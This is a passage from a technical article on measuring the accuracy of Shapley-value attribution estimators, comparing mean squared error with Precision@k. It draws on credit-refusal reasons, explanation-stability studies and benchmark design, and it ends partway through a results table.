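The commentary also describes ways to select the reasons. In one, the lender takes the factors on which the applicant's points fell furthest below the average for all applicants. If the scorecard adds up points for each factor, this method is a Shapley ranking, because each shortfall is the factor's Shapley value with the sign reversed, under the marginal removal rule with all applicants as the data. The commentary also accepts a comparison with applicants who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, which amounts to drawing the replacement values from that group. A lender can calculate the Shapley values exactly for a simple scorecard but usually has to estimate them for a more complex model, and estimation errors can then change the reasons in the letter.

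### The case for squared error

Unlike Precision@k, MSE doesn't require choosing k. The interviewed data scientists look at five to ten features and American lenders give about four reasons, so a benchmark that reports Precision@5 may not help either group. Methods A and B tie at k = 3 but differ at k = 2, so the choice of k determines whether the benchmark shows a difference between them.

Mean squared error (MSE) is the safer criterion when the tester doesn't know how people will use the explanation. A small MSE limits how wrong a top-k list can be, but a perfect Precision@k doesn't guarantee that the attribution sizes are accurate.

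Squared error gives a similar guarantee to anyone who adds scores up. Take a group of m features and let E be the error of their total. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared errors inside the group add up to at least E²/m. If the estimate satisfies efficiency, the errors outside the group add up to −E, so their squares add up to at least E²/(d − m). Together these cannot exceed the total squared error, d · MSE, which gives

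$$|E|\ \le\ \sqrt{m\,(d-m)\cdot\text{MSE}}.$$

For the total of features 1 and 2, the error bound is 0.024 for method A and 0.28 for method B, and the actual errors are 0.015 and 0.25. Setting m = 1 in the formula bounds the error in any single feature's score at 0.019 for A and 0.22 for B.

An auditor who checks for discrimination needs this kind of guarantee. Suppose feature 4 is the applicant's age, with a reference value of 0.02. Method A gives 0.02 and method B gives −0.05, so B gets the direction of the effect wrong. Precision@k cannot reveal this mistake for k up to 3, because age is not among the top three features in either B's estimate or the reference.

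Many users also average scores over a dataset to see what a model relies on in general. Goldwasser and Hooker describe most global importance measures, including the mean absolute SHAP value and the mean absolute LIME score, as averages of scores on individual data points. Top-k lists are not enough to compute such an average. A feature that ranks fourth in every prediction never appears in a top-three list, but it may have a higher average than one that ranks first in a few predictions and has no effect in the rest.

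Noise in the individual scores can distort these averages even when we average over many predictions. Suppose a feature has no effect on any prediction, and its estimates have normally distributed errors with mean zero and standard deviation σ. Taking absolute values stops positive and negative errors from canceling, so the feature's mean absolute score is about 0.8σ instead of zero, however many predictions we average over. The distortion cannot exceed the root mean squared error of the feature's scores across the predictions, so a low squared error is enough to keep the average accurate.

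Payments also depend on the sizes of the attributions. Suppose three companies supply the flat's floor area, district and balcony data, and split a 9,000-euro fee in proportion to their Shapley values. The estimate 7, 2, 0 overpays the floor-area company by 1,667 euros, and the estimate 4, 5, 0 overpays the district company by the same amount. The two estimates misallocate the same amount of money, which is consistent with their equal MSE, even though their Precision@1 differs.

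European law offers some support for reporting the size of effects, though not specifically for Shapley values. The Court of Justice of the European Union's judgment in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a woman who was refused a mobile phone contract because an automated assessment had rated her credit as too low. The scoring company told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight, but an Austrian court found this explanation insufficient. An expert later appointed by a Vienna court thought she should receive, among other things, the formula and the value she got for each factor.

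The CJEU ruled that people must be able to understand which of their data a company used and how. It said that handing over an algorithm is not enough, and suggested that a company could tell people how far a change in their data would have changed the result. A list of feature names does not provide that information, and neither do exact Shapley values. In the flat example, removing the floor area while keeping the other features lowers the price by 70,000 euros, but the Shapley value of the floor area is about 53,000 euros because it also averages over coalitions without the district. A company that wants to follow the court's suggestion can run its model on changed data and report the new result.

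### Repeated runs of the same explanation

Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, measured how much SHAP explanations change across repeated calculations for the same model and input. They used four tabular datasets and five types of model: decision trees, random forests, XGBoost (boosted trees), a standard neural network and FT-Transformer (a transformer for tabular data).

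For each prediction, they ran KernelSHAP five times, each time drawing replacement values from a different set of 100 training rows, and compared all ten pairs of runs. Repeating the experiment with permutation sampling gave similar results. The budget was at most 1,024 coalitions, which covers every coalition when there are ten features or fewer. Three of the datasets are that small, so differences between their KernelSHAP runs should come from the replacement rows, which define a slightly different game each time. On German Credit, which has 16 features, sampling coalitions adds further noise.

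They measured the difference between two runs in three ways:

- **ℓ2 distance** is the square root of the summed squared differences between the scores. Its square divided by the number of features is the MSE with one run in place of the reference.
- **Top-3 Jaccard distance** is 1 minus the number of features in both top-three lists divided by the number in either. It is 0 for identical lists, 0.5 when one feature differs, 0.8 when two differ and 1 when all three do. The ranking is by absolute score.
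- **Rank-biased overlap** compares the two rankings at every depth and gives the top places more weight.

To judge whether a difference is large, Hwang and colleagues compared it with random explanations. For the ℓ2 distance, they divided a total score of 0.4 among the features at random, twice and independently, with a group of top features receiving 60 to 80 percent on average. They calculated the typical distance between the two results for a range of settings and used the smallest as the threshold. For the rankings, they took one ordering, shuffled it slightly to get two new ones (a procedure known as the Mallows model), and again used the smallest average distance. These results are for KernelSHAP with randomly chosen rows and FT-Transformer, the model with the highest Top-3 figures:

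| Dataset | Rows | Features | Run pairs above ℓ2 threshold | Run pairs above Top-3 threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | 988 | 16 | 0% | 28% |
| Diabetes | 392 | 8 | 0% | 30% |
| ACS Income (Virginia) | 45,960 | 8 | 0% | 24% |
| Give Me Some Credit | 45,000 | 10 | 0% | 49% |

The zeros are rounded, but they hold for all the models. Hwang and colleagues call this an illusion of stability, but the contrast is partly due to the thresholds. Under their formula, the ℓ2 threshold for Give Me Some Credit is about 0.125, while explanations from 100 random rows were on average only 0.006 to 0.010 away from those that used all the training data. Two runs can therefore differ by several times their usual error without coming near the threshold. The Top-3 threshold is much stricter. On German Credit it is 0.298, and the smallest possible change in a top-three list gives a distance of 0.5,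 so any change to the list exceeds it.

The ℓ2 threshold can allow large changes in a feature's score and rank, as it does for one applicant in German Credit. FT-Transformer gave this applicant a 94 percent probability of being a bad risk. One run ranked credit amount, existing credits and loan duration highest, while another ranked savings, checking account and credit history highest. Over five runs, the score for existing credits ranged from 0.004 to 0.084 and its rank from 11th to 2nd. A score that varies twentyfold is hardly stable, but this change on its own is below the threshold of about 0.13 for this dataset. The case is extreme because no feature was in the applicant's top three in at least four of the five runs, whereas three features were for the median prediction in the dataset.

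The counts that don't rely on a threshold are better evidence. With FT-Transformer on Give Me Some Credit, the top feature differed in 42.9 percent of run pairs. Choosing the rows more carefully, with a method called Compress Then Explain, reduced this to 32.0 percent. The top feature was much more stable on German Credit and Diabetes, where the feature with the highest average score came first in 96 to 97 percent of runs. Hwang and colleagues also found that the top three features differed in 78 to 84 percent of run pairs on a medical dataset with 278 features.

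The leading features probably change because many features have small scores that lie close together, so a small error is enough to reorder them. This can happen even when the model is very confident. Because the scores are close, naming the wrong leading feature often loses little predicted probability. By the value bound, the loss is at most 0.014 when the distance from the full-data explanation is 0.010. An auditor might ignore an error of that size, but an applicant who gets one reason today and a different one tomorrow probably would not.

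A stable list can also be wrong. When Hwang and colleagues replaced the random rows with 100 cluster centres from the k-means algorithm, the explanations varied much less from run to run. But on Give Me Some Credit, their average ℓ2 distance from the full-data explanations rose to between 0.026 and 0.051, and 78 to 90 percent of their top-three lists differed by more than the threshold. For decision trees the figure was 89 percent, against 6 percent with random rows. Cluster centres define a different game, which repeating the calculation cannot reveal. Random rows did better on both ℓ2 distance and top-three lists, so the study is evidence that small errors can change a list, but much weaker evidence that the two criteria would choose different methods.

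Hwang and colleagues recommend reporting several runs together, giving each feature's median score, the range of its scores and ranks, and how often it is in the top three. A lender could then see when two reasons are practically tied before choosing one for the letter. On the two small datasets, retraining the model generally changed the explanations more than drawing new replacement rows did, and a better estimator would not reduce the changes caused by retraining.

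### Tests with human decision-makers

There is little evidence that either property helps people make better decisions. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) collected 3,735 case reviews from 37 participants, including professional fraud analysts. The cases came from five risk datasets, one of which contained real financial transactions. Participants saw the model's score with or without an explanation. The explanation combined a bar chart of Shapley values with the main reasons in words, so it gave both the sizes of the attributions and the names of the main features. The study used eight versions of the Shapley value, which differ in how they replace missing features.

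None of the eight versions reliably improved accuracy. The odds of a correct decision were between 0.76 and 1.19 times those without an explanation, and the differences were within the noise. Several versions still made participants more confident. Conditional removal raised the odds of reporting higher confidence to 1.58 times those without an explanation. A counterfactual version, which takes replacement values from altered cases that lead to a chosen output, raised them to 1.55 times.

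Oliveira e Silva and colleagues compared a neural network's estimates of Shapley values with KernelSHAP references from a large sample. The estimates were worst by both criteria for the conditional and counterfactual versions. On average, the network found 72 percent of the top three features for the conditional version and 63 percent for the counterfactual version, compared with 90 percent for the version that replaces missing features with zero. Yet the conditional and counterfactual explanations raised participants' confidence the most, and participants rated the zero version the least clear. The poor estimates may not have caused the extra confidence, because each version is a different game and gives the reader different information. But the results suggest that users can't judge how well an explanation was estimated by how convincing it looks.

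Experts have trouble with conflicting explanations too. In an online study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 data scientists pairs of explanations that disagreed and asked which they would rely on. In 86 percent of the responses, the data scientists either used an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or did not know how to decide. Krishna and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues, in which supposedly interpretable models made people worse at noticing and correcting the models' mistakes.

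None of these experiments varied the accuracy of the estimates while keeping the game the same. A direct test would show analysts explanations of the same prediction with equal MSE and different Precision@k, or the reverse, and compare their decisions. For now, the choice of criterion has to follow from the task:

| Use | What the user acts on | Suitable criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Picking genes for further study | Names | Precision@k, with k set to the number the laboratory can study |
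| Giving reasons for a credit refusal | Names, and sizes to decide how many reasons are principal | Precision@4 on the features that lowered the score, and MSE |
| Checking whether salary counts more than credit score | Order of two features | Error of the difference between their scores |
| Averaging scores into global importance | Sizes | MSE for each feature across predictions |
| Measuring the effect of a protected attribute | Size and sign of one score | Squared error of that score |
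| Dividing a payment | All sizes | MSE, with efficiency enforced |
| Showing an analyst a bar chart of the top features | Names and sizes | Precision@k and MSE |
| Telling people how a change in their data would change the result | The model's output on the changed data | Neither, since a new run of the model answers the question |

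## Setting up a fair measurement of both

To compare estimators, a benchmark computes reference values for a set of predictions, runs every estimator on the same games and scores the results with MSE and Precision@k. Choices at each step can change which estimator scores best. Most mistakes also produce recognisable patterns in the results.

### Reference values

With up to about 16 features, a benchmark can evaluate every coalition (65,536 of them at 16 features) and calculate the Shapley values exactly. The Python package *shapiq* (Muschalik, Baniecki and colleagues, 2024) stores the output for every coalition in all its benchmark games of up to 16 features, so research groups can grade their methods against the same numbers.

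Larger games usually need a tree model and an algorithm like TreeSHAP. Such algorithms are exact in theory, but computers round intermediate results, and some algorithms magnify the rounding errors. Li, Yu and Low (2026), in *TreeGrad-Ranker*, found this problem in Linear TreeShap, one of the fastest methods and one that shapiq includes. Linear TreeShap stores polynomials as their values at a set of points and inverts a matrix to recover the result. The matrix's condition number, an upper bound on how much the inversion can magnify rounding errors, exceeds 100,000 at a tree depth of 20 and grows exponentially with depth.

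Li and colleagues trained trees of depth 36 to 64 on a dataset with 11 features, few enough to check the results by full enumeration. Averaged over five predictions, Linear TreeShap's error was up to 10^15 times that of their algorithm, TreeGrad-Shap. A computer works with about 16 digits, so an error that much larger can be as large as the attributions. Replacing the matrix with a well-conditioned one did not fully solve the problem. In one variant that did this, the error was 10^−8 with 35 points and about 10 with 65.

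TreeGrad-Shap avoids the inversion. It makes each feature visible with probability t, calculates how the expected output responds to each feature, and averages the responses over t from 0 to 1. For a tree of depth D, the response is a polynomial in t, so a weighted average over about D/2 well-chosen values of t gives the exact answer. The weights are positive and add up to 1, so they do not magnify rounding errors. *Quadrature-TreeSHAP* (Yu, 2026) uses the same kind of average and reports that eight values of t are enough in practice to reach machine precision.

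These errors matter most for very deep trees. At depth 20, losing five or six of 16 digits still leaves the reference values far more accurate than any sampling method. But random forests often have no depth limit, so their reference values are worth checking. A quick test is whether the values add up to v(all) − v(none), although this misses errors that cancel. A better test is to train equally deep trees on about ten features and compare the algorithm's results with full enumeration.

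When neither enumeration nor a tree algorithm is possible, the reference has to come from a very long sampling run, which has an error of its own. If that error is zero on average and independent of the estimate's error, then on average

$$\text{measured MSE}=\text{true MSE}+\text{MSE of the reference}.$$

Suppose two methods have true MSEs of 0.0001 and 0.0004, and the reference has an MSE of 0.001. Their measured MSEs are 0.0011 and 0.0014, so a fourfold difference shrinks to 27 percent. As the budget grows, the measured error of every method levels off at the reference's own MSE. Precision@k also levels off below 1, because the reference misorders some features near the top-k cutoff. If the reference and an estimate share sampled coalitions, their errors are correlated and the estimate looks better than it is.

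Sampling can need more evaluations to get the ranking right than to get the values close. Pölsterl, Aigner and Wachinger (2021) tested several methods on synthetic shapes made of 16 points in *Scalable, Axiomatic Explanations of Deep Alzheimer's Diagnosis from Heterogeneous Data*. With 32,000 evaluations, about half as many as the exact values needed, sampling had an MSE of 0.0008, but its Spearman correlation with the exact ranking was only 0.95.

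### The same game and the same budget

The reference and the estimators must use the same removal rule. This is easy to get wrong with trees, because many tree algorithms have their own rule. One such rule, called path-dependent, follows both branches when a split needs a missing feature and weights them by the share of training data that went each way. *QuadraSHAP* (2026) notes that TreeGrad-Shap and Quadrature-TreeSHAP both use this rule, so neither can provide reference values for a KernelSHAP run that fills in missing features from the data. For their tabular games, Fumagalli and colleagues use path-dependent values and let the estimators query the same game. For their image and text games, they use a fixed baseline and full enumeration.

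In the earlier example of a model that multiplies two inputs, the exact values for one baseline have an MSE of 0.25 when graded against those for the other, and more evaluations cannot reduce it. A mismatch is therefore easy to detect in a small game. If an estimator that should be exact after all 2^d evaluations still has an error, it is probably estimating a different game.

Counting the budget in samples instead of evaluations of the game favours methods that use more evaluations per sample. Sampling each feature's effect separately takes two evaluations per effect, while permutation sampling reuses outputs and needs only about one. If each method gets 1,000 sampled effects, the separate sampler uses about twice as many evaluations. Since sampling variance is inversely proportional to the budget, its MSE at every point on the curve is about half what it would be if both methods had the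 same number of evaluations.

Methods should also be compared with the same optional sampling improvements. Rundel, Witter and colleagues (2026) ran existing estimators in *ShapleyOG* with shapiq's default settings, so KernelSHAP drew coalitions without their complements, while Leverage SHAP, Musco and Witter's variant, drew each coalition with its complement. On a crime dataset with 101 features and 256 evaluations, Leverage SHAP's squared error was less than a third of KernelSHAP's. Paired sampling may explain some of that difference. Fumagalli and colleagues prove that it makes KernelSHAP return the same estimates as a regression that also includes every product of two features, provided the sample is large enough to fit that regression.

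Methods with the same evaluation budget can still have different running times. ShapleyOG chooses each new pair of coalitions based on the earlier outputs, which takes extra computation. Rundel and colleagues therefore also compare methods by total time, for several assumed evaluation times. At 0.01 seconds per evaluation, the non-adaptive method OddSHAP reaches a given accuracy sooner. At 0.1 seconds or more, ShapleyOG is more accurate for the same total time.

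### A common scale for squared error

MSE depends on the units of the output. The estimate 7, 2, 0 for the flat has an MSE of 1.56 in tens of thousands of euros, but about 156 million in euros. Even within one dataset, predictions with large attributions can dominate the average. Scale doesn't affect precision@k, so without a common scale the two criteria weight the same predictions differently.

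One solution is to divide by the size of the reference values:

$$\text{NMSE}=\frac{\sum_i(\hat\phi_i-\phi_i)^2}{\sum_i\phi_i^2}.$$

An estimate that sets every score to zero has a normalised MSE (NMSE) of 1. In Rundel and colleagues' tests on the crime dataset, the estimator SVARM had an NMSE of 5.4 at 256 evaluations, so returning only zeros would have been more accurate. In the six-feature example, the NMSE is 0.001 for method A and 0.137 for method B. Giving every feature an equal share of the total has an NMSE of 0.61, so a method that satisfies efficiency should do better than that.

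Another solution is to rescale each game so that its attributions add up to 1, which divides the MSE by the square of the total. This works badly when positive and negative attributions nearly cancel. If feature 6 had a reference value of −1.09 instead of −0.10, the total would be 0.01. Method A's rescaled MSE would then be 0.75 instead of 0.000075, although its errors had not changed. Its NMSE would be only 0.0003.

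Rundel and colleagues rescale their games in this way, skip those whose total is too close to zero, and then report NMSE, which the rescaling does not affect. Skipping these games avoids dividing by nearly zero, but it removes predictions in which strong features offset each other, so a benchmark should report how many games it skipped.

The method of averaging matters too. Suppose that method C has an NMSE of 0.001 on 29 predictions and 1 on the thirtieth, while method D has 0.002 on all of them:

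| | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Average rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Method C | 0.034 | 0.0013 | 1.03 |
| Method D | 0.002 | 0.002 | 1.97 |

D is better by a factor of 17 on the arithmetic mean, and C is better on the other two. The geometric mean averages the logarithms, so a single failure has much less influence, but very small errors can distort it. If one of 30 predictions has an NMSE of 10^−15 and the rest have 0.001, the geometric mean falls to 0.0004, and a single exact result makes it zero. Average ranks ignore the size of the errors.

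An auditor who cannot tolerate an occasional useless explanation should look at the arithmetic mean or the worst cases. Rundel and colleagues report all three averages and reach the same overall conclusion with each, which is more convincing than a result from any single average. If removing one prediction changes the ranking of the methods, the ranking reflects that prediction rather than a general difference between the methods.

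### Choosing k and the direction of the ranking

The tester should fix k before seeing any results. Reporting neighbouring values also helps, because if a method leads at k = 5 but not at 4 or 6, the lead probably comes from a few narrow gaps. Kolpaczki, Nielen and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Antithetic Sampling for Top-k Shapley Identification*, test a range of k and find that the order of the methods depends on it.

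The features can be in order of signed or absolute score, and published work uses both. Kolpaczki and colleagues use signed values and leave absolute ones to future work, whereas Pölsterl and colleagues use absolute values for one of their ranking scores. Consider a refused loan application and two methods with similar MSEs:

| | Reference | Method E | Method F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salary | 0.30 | 0.27 | 0.30 |
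| Savings | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Time in job | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.15 |
| Debt | −0.25 | −0.34 | −0.25 |
| Missed payments | −0.40 | −0.28 | −0.40 |
| MSE | | 0.0047 | 0.0040 |

The three possible rankings give three different results for Precision@2:

| Ranking | Correct top two | Method E | Method F |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest score first | Salary, savings | 1 | 0.5 |
| Largest absolute score first | Missed payments, salary | 0.5 | 1 |
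| Lowest score first | Missed payments, debt | 1 | 1 |

E wins with signed scores, F wins with absolute scores, and they tie on the ranking that a lender needs for a refusal letter.

Rescaling can accidentally reverse a ranking. The reference values in this example add up to −0.10, so dividing them by their total to make them sum to 1 reverses every sign, which puts missed payments first and salary last. This does not change the NMSE, but for every prediction with a negative total, it turns a ranking from the highest score into a ranking from the lowest. It is safer to divide by the absolute value of the total, or to calculate Precision@k before rescaling.

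Another possible mistake is to rank the estimates by absolute score and the reference by signed score. Even perfect estimates for the loan example would then have a Precision@2 of 0.5. Grading the reference values against themselves catches this mistake, since the result should be 1.

### Ties and near-ties

If two features have exactly the same reference value at the border, there is more than one correct list. Kolpaczki and colleagues therefore accept any list of k features whose reference values have the highest possible total. They use three scores:

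- **Binary precision** is 1 if the list is one of the correct ones and 0 otherwise. Its average over many runs estimates the probability of a perfect list.
- **Ratio precision** is the share of listed features that also appear in the correct list closest to it. Without ties it equals Precision@k.
- **Inclusion-exclusion error**, which they take from work by Kariyappa and colleagues (2024), measures how far the worst mistake is from the border. Let b be the lowest reference value in a correct list. The error is the smallest ε such that every listed feature is worth at least b − ε and every unlisted feature at most b + ε.

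In the six-feature example, b is 0.30 at k = 2. Method A lists features 1 and 3. Feature 3 is worth 0.28, which is 0.02 below the border, and no unlisted feature is above it, so the inclusion-exclusion error is 0.02. Other lists compare as follows:

| Listed features | Binary precision | Ratio precision | Inclusion-exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
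| 2 and 3 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.20 |
| 1 and 6 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.40 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 0.28 |

Ratio precision gives the middle three lists the same score, but the inclusion-exclusion error distinguishes A's near miss from a list with feature 6. But this error counts only the largest miss, so it is smaller for the list of features 3 and 4 than for the list of 1 and 6, even though the first list has no correct feature and a lower total value. The inclusion-exclusion error is also in the units of the output, so it needs the same rescaling as MSE before being averaged over predictions.

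Ties among the estimates, such as the zeros in a sparse fit, need a rule as well. Most sorting functions break ties by column order, so a method that returns only zeros can score well if the dataset's most important columns come first. Shuffling the columns before each run exposes the problem, and averaging over all ways of breaking the tie removes it.

Near-ties in the reference are harder to handle. Features that a tree model never uses should all score zero, but rounding can leave one at 10^−17 and another at −10^−17. Treating values within a small tolerance as equal fixes this. If the reference is estimated by sampling, the tolerance should depend on its standard error, because a gap between the kth and (k+1)th values that is smaller than this error doesn't reliably separate the top k features from the rest.

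### Scores for the whole ranking

Spearman correlation compares complete rankings. Without ties, and with $r_i$ for the difference between feature i's two ranks, it is

$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum_i r_i^2}{d(d^2-1)}.$$

The rank correlation is 1 for identical rankings, −1 for opposite ones and 0 on average for a random one. It gives every position the same weight, so Method A's swap of features 2 and 3 lowers it to 0.943, and so would a swap of features 4 and 5, which contribute almost nothing. In a game with 101 features, most of the score may depend on the order of features that nobody will look at.

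NDCG (normalised discounted cumulative gain) gives more weight to features ranked near the top. It is the search-engine measure that Cossock and Zhang studied, divided by its highest possible value. In a common version, the feature in place r contributes its absolute reference value divided by log₂(r + 1). A's swap gives an NDCG of 0.997, and swapping features 4 and 5 gives 0.9993.

NDCG values can look impressive when the ranking is poor. In the six-feature example, a random order has an average NDCG of 0.75, and even the completely reversed order gets 0.54. Pölsterl and colleagues' results on 100 synthetic shapes need to be read with this in mind:

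| Method | Evaluations | MSE | Spearman | NDCG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | 32,000 | 0.0008 | 0.95 | 0.999 |
| Sampling | 512 | 0.034 | 0.54 | 0.948 |
| SVEHNN | 512 | 0.044 | 0.69 | 0.964 |
| Occlusion | 17 | 16.1 | 0.32 | 0.866 |

Occlusion, which removes one feature at a time from the full input, has an MSE too large to be useful and a weak Spearman correlation, but an NDCG of 0.866. Pölsterl and colleagues' SVEHNN treats the choice of visible features as uncertainty and passes it through the network. With 512 evaluations each, SVEHNN ranks the features better than sampling but has a larger MSE, which Pölsterl and colleagues attribute to an approximation inside the network's layers.

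### Correcting for chance

A random list of k features contains each correct feature with probability k/d, so its average Precision@k is k/d. A corrected score sets this level to 0 and keeps a perfect list at 1:

$$\text{corrected Precision@}k=\frac{\text{Precision@}k-k/d}{1-k/d}.$$

The games of Fumagalli and colleagues have between 8 and 101 features, which makes the same Precision@5 mean very different things:

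| Features | Precision@5 of a random list | Corrected score for a Precision@5 of 0.8 | Cost of one wrong feature after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.625 | 0.47 | 0.53 |
| 14 | 0.357 | 0.69 | 0.31 |
| 101 | 0.050 | 0.79 | 0.21 |

Within one game, the correction cannot change the order of the methods, because it applies the same formula to all of them, but it can change their order in an average over several games. Suppose one method scores 0.8 in a game with 8 features and 0.9 in a game with 101, while another scores 0.9 in the first game and 0.75 in the second. The first method's average is higher before correction (0.85 against 0.825) but lower after it (0.68 against 0.74). The correction gives small games and their noise more influence on the average, so the results for each game should appear next to any pooled figure.

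Ties can raise the chance level far above k/d. If only three of 101 features have a positive reference value and the rest are zero, any two of the zeros complete a correct top five. A random list then has an average ratio precision of 0.43 instead of 0.05. In such cases, scoring a few thousand shuffled lists gives the correct chance level.

A random list is also a weak baseline. In many tabular datasets the same few features matter for most predictions, so a fixed list of the features that matter most on average may score well, as the naive recommender did, even though it is the same for every prediction. If an estimator barely improves on the fixed list, its high Precision@k mostly reflects the dataset.

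### What 30 predictions can show

Precision@5 has only six possible values for a single prediction, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.2. With eight features it has four, because two lists of five must share at least two features. Once the top five are correct, the score cannot rise, but MSE can keep falling. For one image game, Rundel and colleagues report that ShapleyOG's NMSE fell from 0.0018 at 256 evaluations to 0.000033 at 1,024. If the top five were already correct at 256 evaluations, Precision@5 would not show any of this improvement.

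The gap bound implies that every method with an MSE below 0.0056 gets the top three features right in the six-feature example, so methods with MSEs of 0.005 and 0.000005 both have a Precision@3 of 1. When several methods reach 1, Precision@k can't show which is more accurate. Testing at smaller budgets, or reporting how many evaluations each method needs to reach a given precision, can separate them.

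A score of 1 also makes the usual error bar misleading. If all 30 lists in a test are perfect, the standard error is zero, but a method that gets 9 percent of its lists wrong would have about a 6 percent chance of getting all 30 right.

When scores are below the ceiling, the 30 predictions per game that Fumagalli and colleagues use are enough to detect only fairly large differences. If Precision@5 varies between predictions with a standard deviation of 0.2, the average of 30 has a standard error of 0.037 and a 95 percent interval of about ±0.07. Comparing two methods on the same predictions is more precise if both tend to score low on the same ones. If the differences between their scores also have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 30 predictions has an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10. Detecting a difference of 0.05 takes about 125 predictions, and 0.02 takes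 almost 800.

Counting the predictions each method wins shows the limit without assuming a standard deviation. If two methods differ on six of 30 predictions, by one feature each, and the same method wins all six, the difference in average Precision@5 is 0.04, and chance would produce a result this one-sided about 3 percent of the time. If one method instead wins ten predictions and loses four, the average difference is still 0.04, but chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 18 percent of the time.

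Repeating each estimator many times on the same predictions helps less than it seems to. With N predictions and R runs on each, the variance of the average is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{predictions}}^2}{N}+\frac{\sigma_{\text{runs}}^2}{N R},$$

and more runs reduce only the second term. Kolpaczki and colleagues' results suggest how large the first can be. They measured how many evaluations permutation sampling needs before a stopping rule accepts its top five, averaged over 200 runs. For one fixed game about a model's accuracy on the Adult census data, the standard error was 3 percent of the average. For games about individual predictions on the same data, it was 24 percent, and they attribute such variation to some predictions being much harder than others. A benchmark that treats 100 runs on each of 30 predictions as 3,000 independent results will report error bars that are far too small.

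Separating two methods usually takes fewer predictions with MSE than with Precision@k, because the methods' errors can differ by a factor of ten or more. If the base-10 logarithm of the NMSE has a standard deviation of 0.5 across predictions, 30 predictions determine the geometric mean to within a factor of about 1.5. A benchmark of this size can therefore show a clear winner by MSE and a reversal by Precision@5 that is only noise. The reversal should count as a real disagreement only if the interval for the mean paired difference in Precision@5 excludes zero.

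## What the two criteria say about estimators on tabular, image and text models

The PolySHAP benchmark by Fumagalli and colleagues grades the same estimates by MSE, Precision@5 and Spearman correlation. It has 15 games, with 30 predictions each:

- Ten games use tables with 8 to 101 features, two of them synthetic. The model is a random forest of ten trees.
- Four games use images, and the features are 9 to 16 regions of the picture. The model is ResNet18, a small convolutional network, or a vision transformer.
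- One game uses 14-word excerpts from film reviews. DistilBERT, a small language model, predicts whether the review is positive.

The largest budget is 20,000 evaluations, or the total number of coalitions if that is smaller. With up to 14 features, this budget covers every coalition, so the regression methods all become exact and tie on every score. With 30 features, it covers about 0.002 percent of the coalitions.

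PolySHAP of order k gives a coefficient to every group of up to k features. It then splits each group's coefficient equally among its members, just as the Shapley value splits the bonuses in the flat example. Order 1 is KernelSHAP. The number of coefficients grows quickly:

| Features | Order 1 | Order 2 | Order 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 36 | 92 |
| 14 | 14 | 105 | 469 |
| 30 | 30 | 465 | 4,525 |
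| 60 | 60 | 1,830 | 36,050 |
| 101 | 101 | 5,151 | 171,801 |

The regression needs more evaluations than it has coefficients. A budget of 20,000 evaluations is enough for order 3 with 30 features but not with 60, where PolySHAP can include only some of the groups of three features.

### Paired sampling as a control

In paired sampling, each coalition comes with its complement, which for {1} in the flat example is {2, 3}. From {1} alone, KernelSHAP gives floor area a score of 4. From the pair, it minimises

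$$(4-\phi_1)^2+\big(2-(9-\phi_1)\big)^2,$$

because efficiency leaves 9 − φ₁ for the other two features. The minimum is at 5.5, close to the exact 5.33. Adding 100 to both outputs would not change this estimate, but KernelSHAP would then get 104 from {1} alone.

The exact Shapley values don't change either, because they depend only on differences between complementary outputs. For floor area,

$$\phi_1=\tfrac13\cdot 9+\tfrac13(4-2)+\tfrac16(8-0)+\tfrac16(4-2)=\tfrac{16}{3}.$$

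In the OddSHAP paper, Fumagalli and colleagues prove this for games of any size and use it to explain why pairing helps. For one pair, write r and r′ for the regression's errors on the coalition and its complement. Then

$$r^2+r'^2=\tfrac12(r-r')^2+\tfrac12(r+r')^2.$$

Adding the product of two features to the regression, with coefficient c, changes the difference between the two fitted outputs by c if the coalition contains both features, by −c if the complement contains both, and by 0 if each contains one. Adding c/2 to each feature's own score would change the difference by the same amount, and PolySHAP makes this same split when it converts a product into Shapley values. The difference term therefore depends only on the estimated Shapley values. The sum term depends only on the coefficients of the products, because efficiency fixes the total. The regression can minimise the two terms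 separately, so including the products doesn't change the estimated Shapley values.

This is why paired KernelSHAP matches paired PolySHAP of order 2 when the sample is large enough. The OddSHAP paper extends this result to every pair of an odd order and the next even order, such as 3 and 4.

Identical estimates must have the same MSE, Precision@5 and Spearman correlation, so a benchmark can use estimators that should produce identical estimates as a control. In Fumagalli and colleagues' results for 14 games, the average MSEs of paired KernelSHAP and paired order 2 agree to both printed digits in 13 games. In the other game they are 5.5 × 10⁻⁷ and 5.4 × 10⁻⁷. Orders 3 and 4 agree in all nine games that have results for both.

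If a benchmark gives these twins different Precision@5 scores on the same coalitions, it probably has a bug or an inconsistent rule for ties. A tester could also give each twin its own random coalitions. Any difference between their scores would then come from sampling noise alone, and a similar difference between two other methods would be weak evidence that one is better.

Without pairing, the methods differ. On the film reviews, order 4 has an MSE of 0.0035, about 54 times that of order 3, but with pairing both have an MSE of 0.000075. Pairing can also change which method has the lower MSE. On NHANES, a health dataset with 79 features, permutation sampling has a lower MSE than KernelSHAP without pairing (0.0076 against 0.012) but a higher MSE with pairing (0.0031 against 0.0026).

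### Large differences in MSE, small ones in Precision@5

The next table shows average MSEs with paired sampling for eight of the games. RegressionMSR fits boosted decision trees to the sampled outputs, calculates the trees' exact Shapley values, and corrects them for the remaining error.

| Game | Features | Permutation sampling | KernelSHAP | PolySHAP, order 3 | RegressionMSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
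| Housing | 8 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴ | 5.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 4.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 4.3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Adult | 14 | 3.3 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ | 6.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
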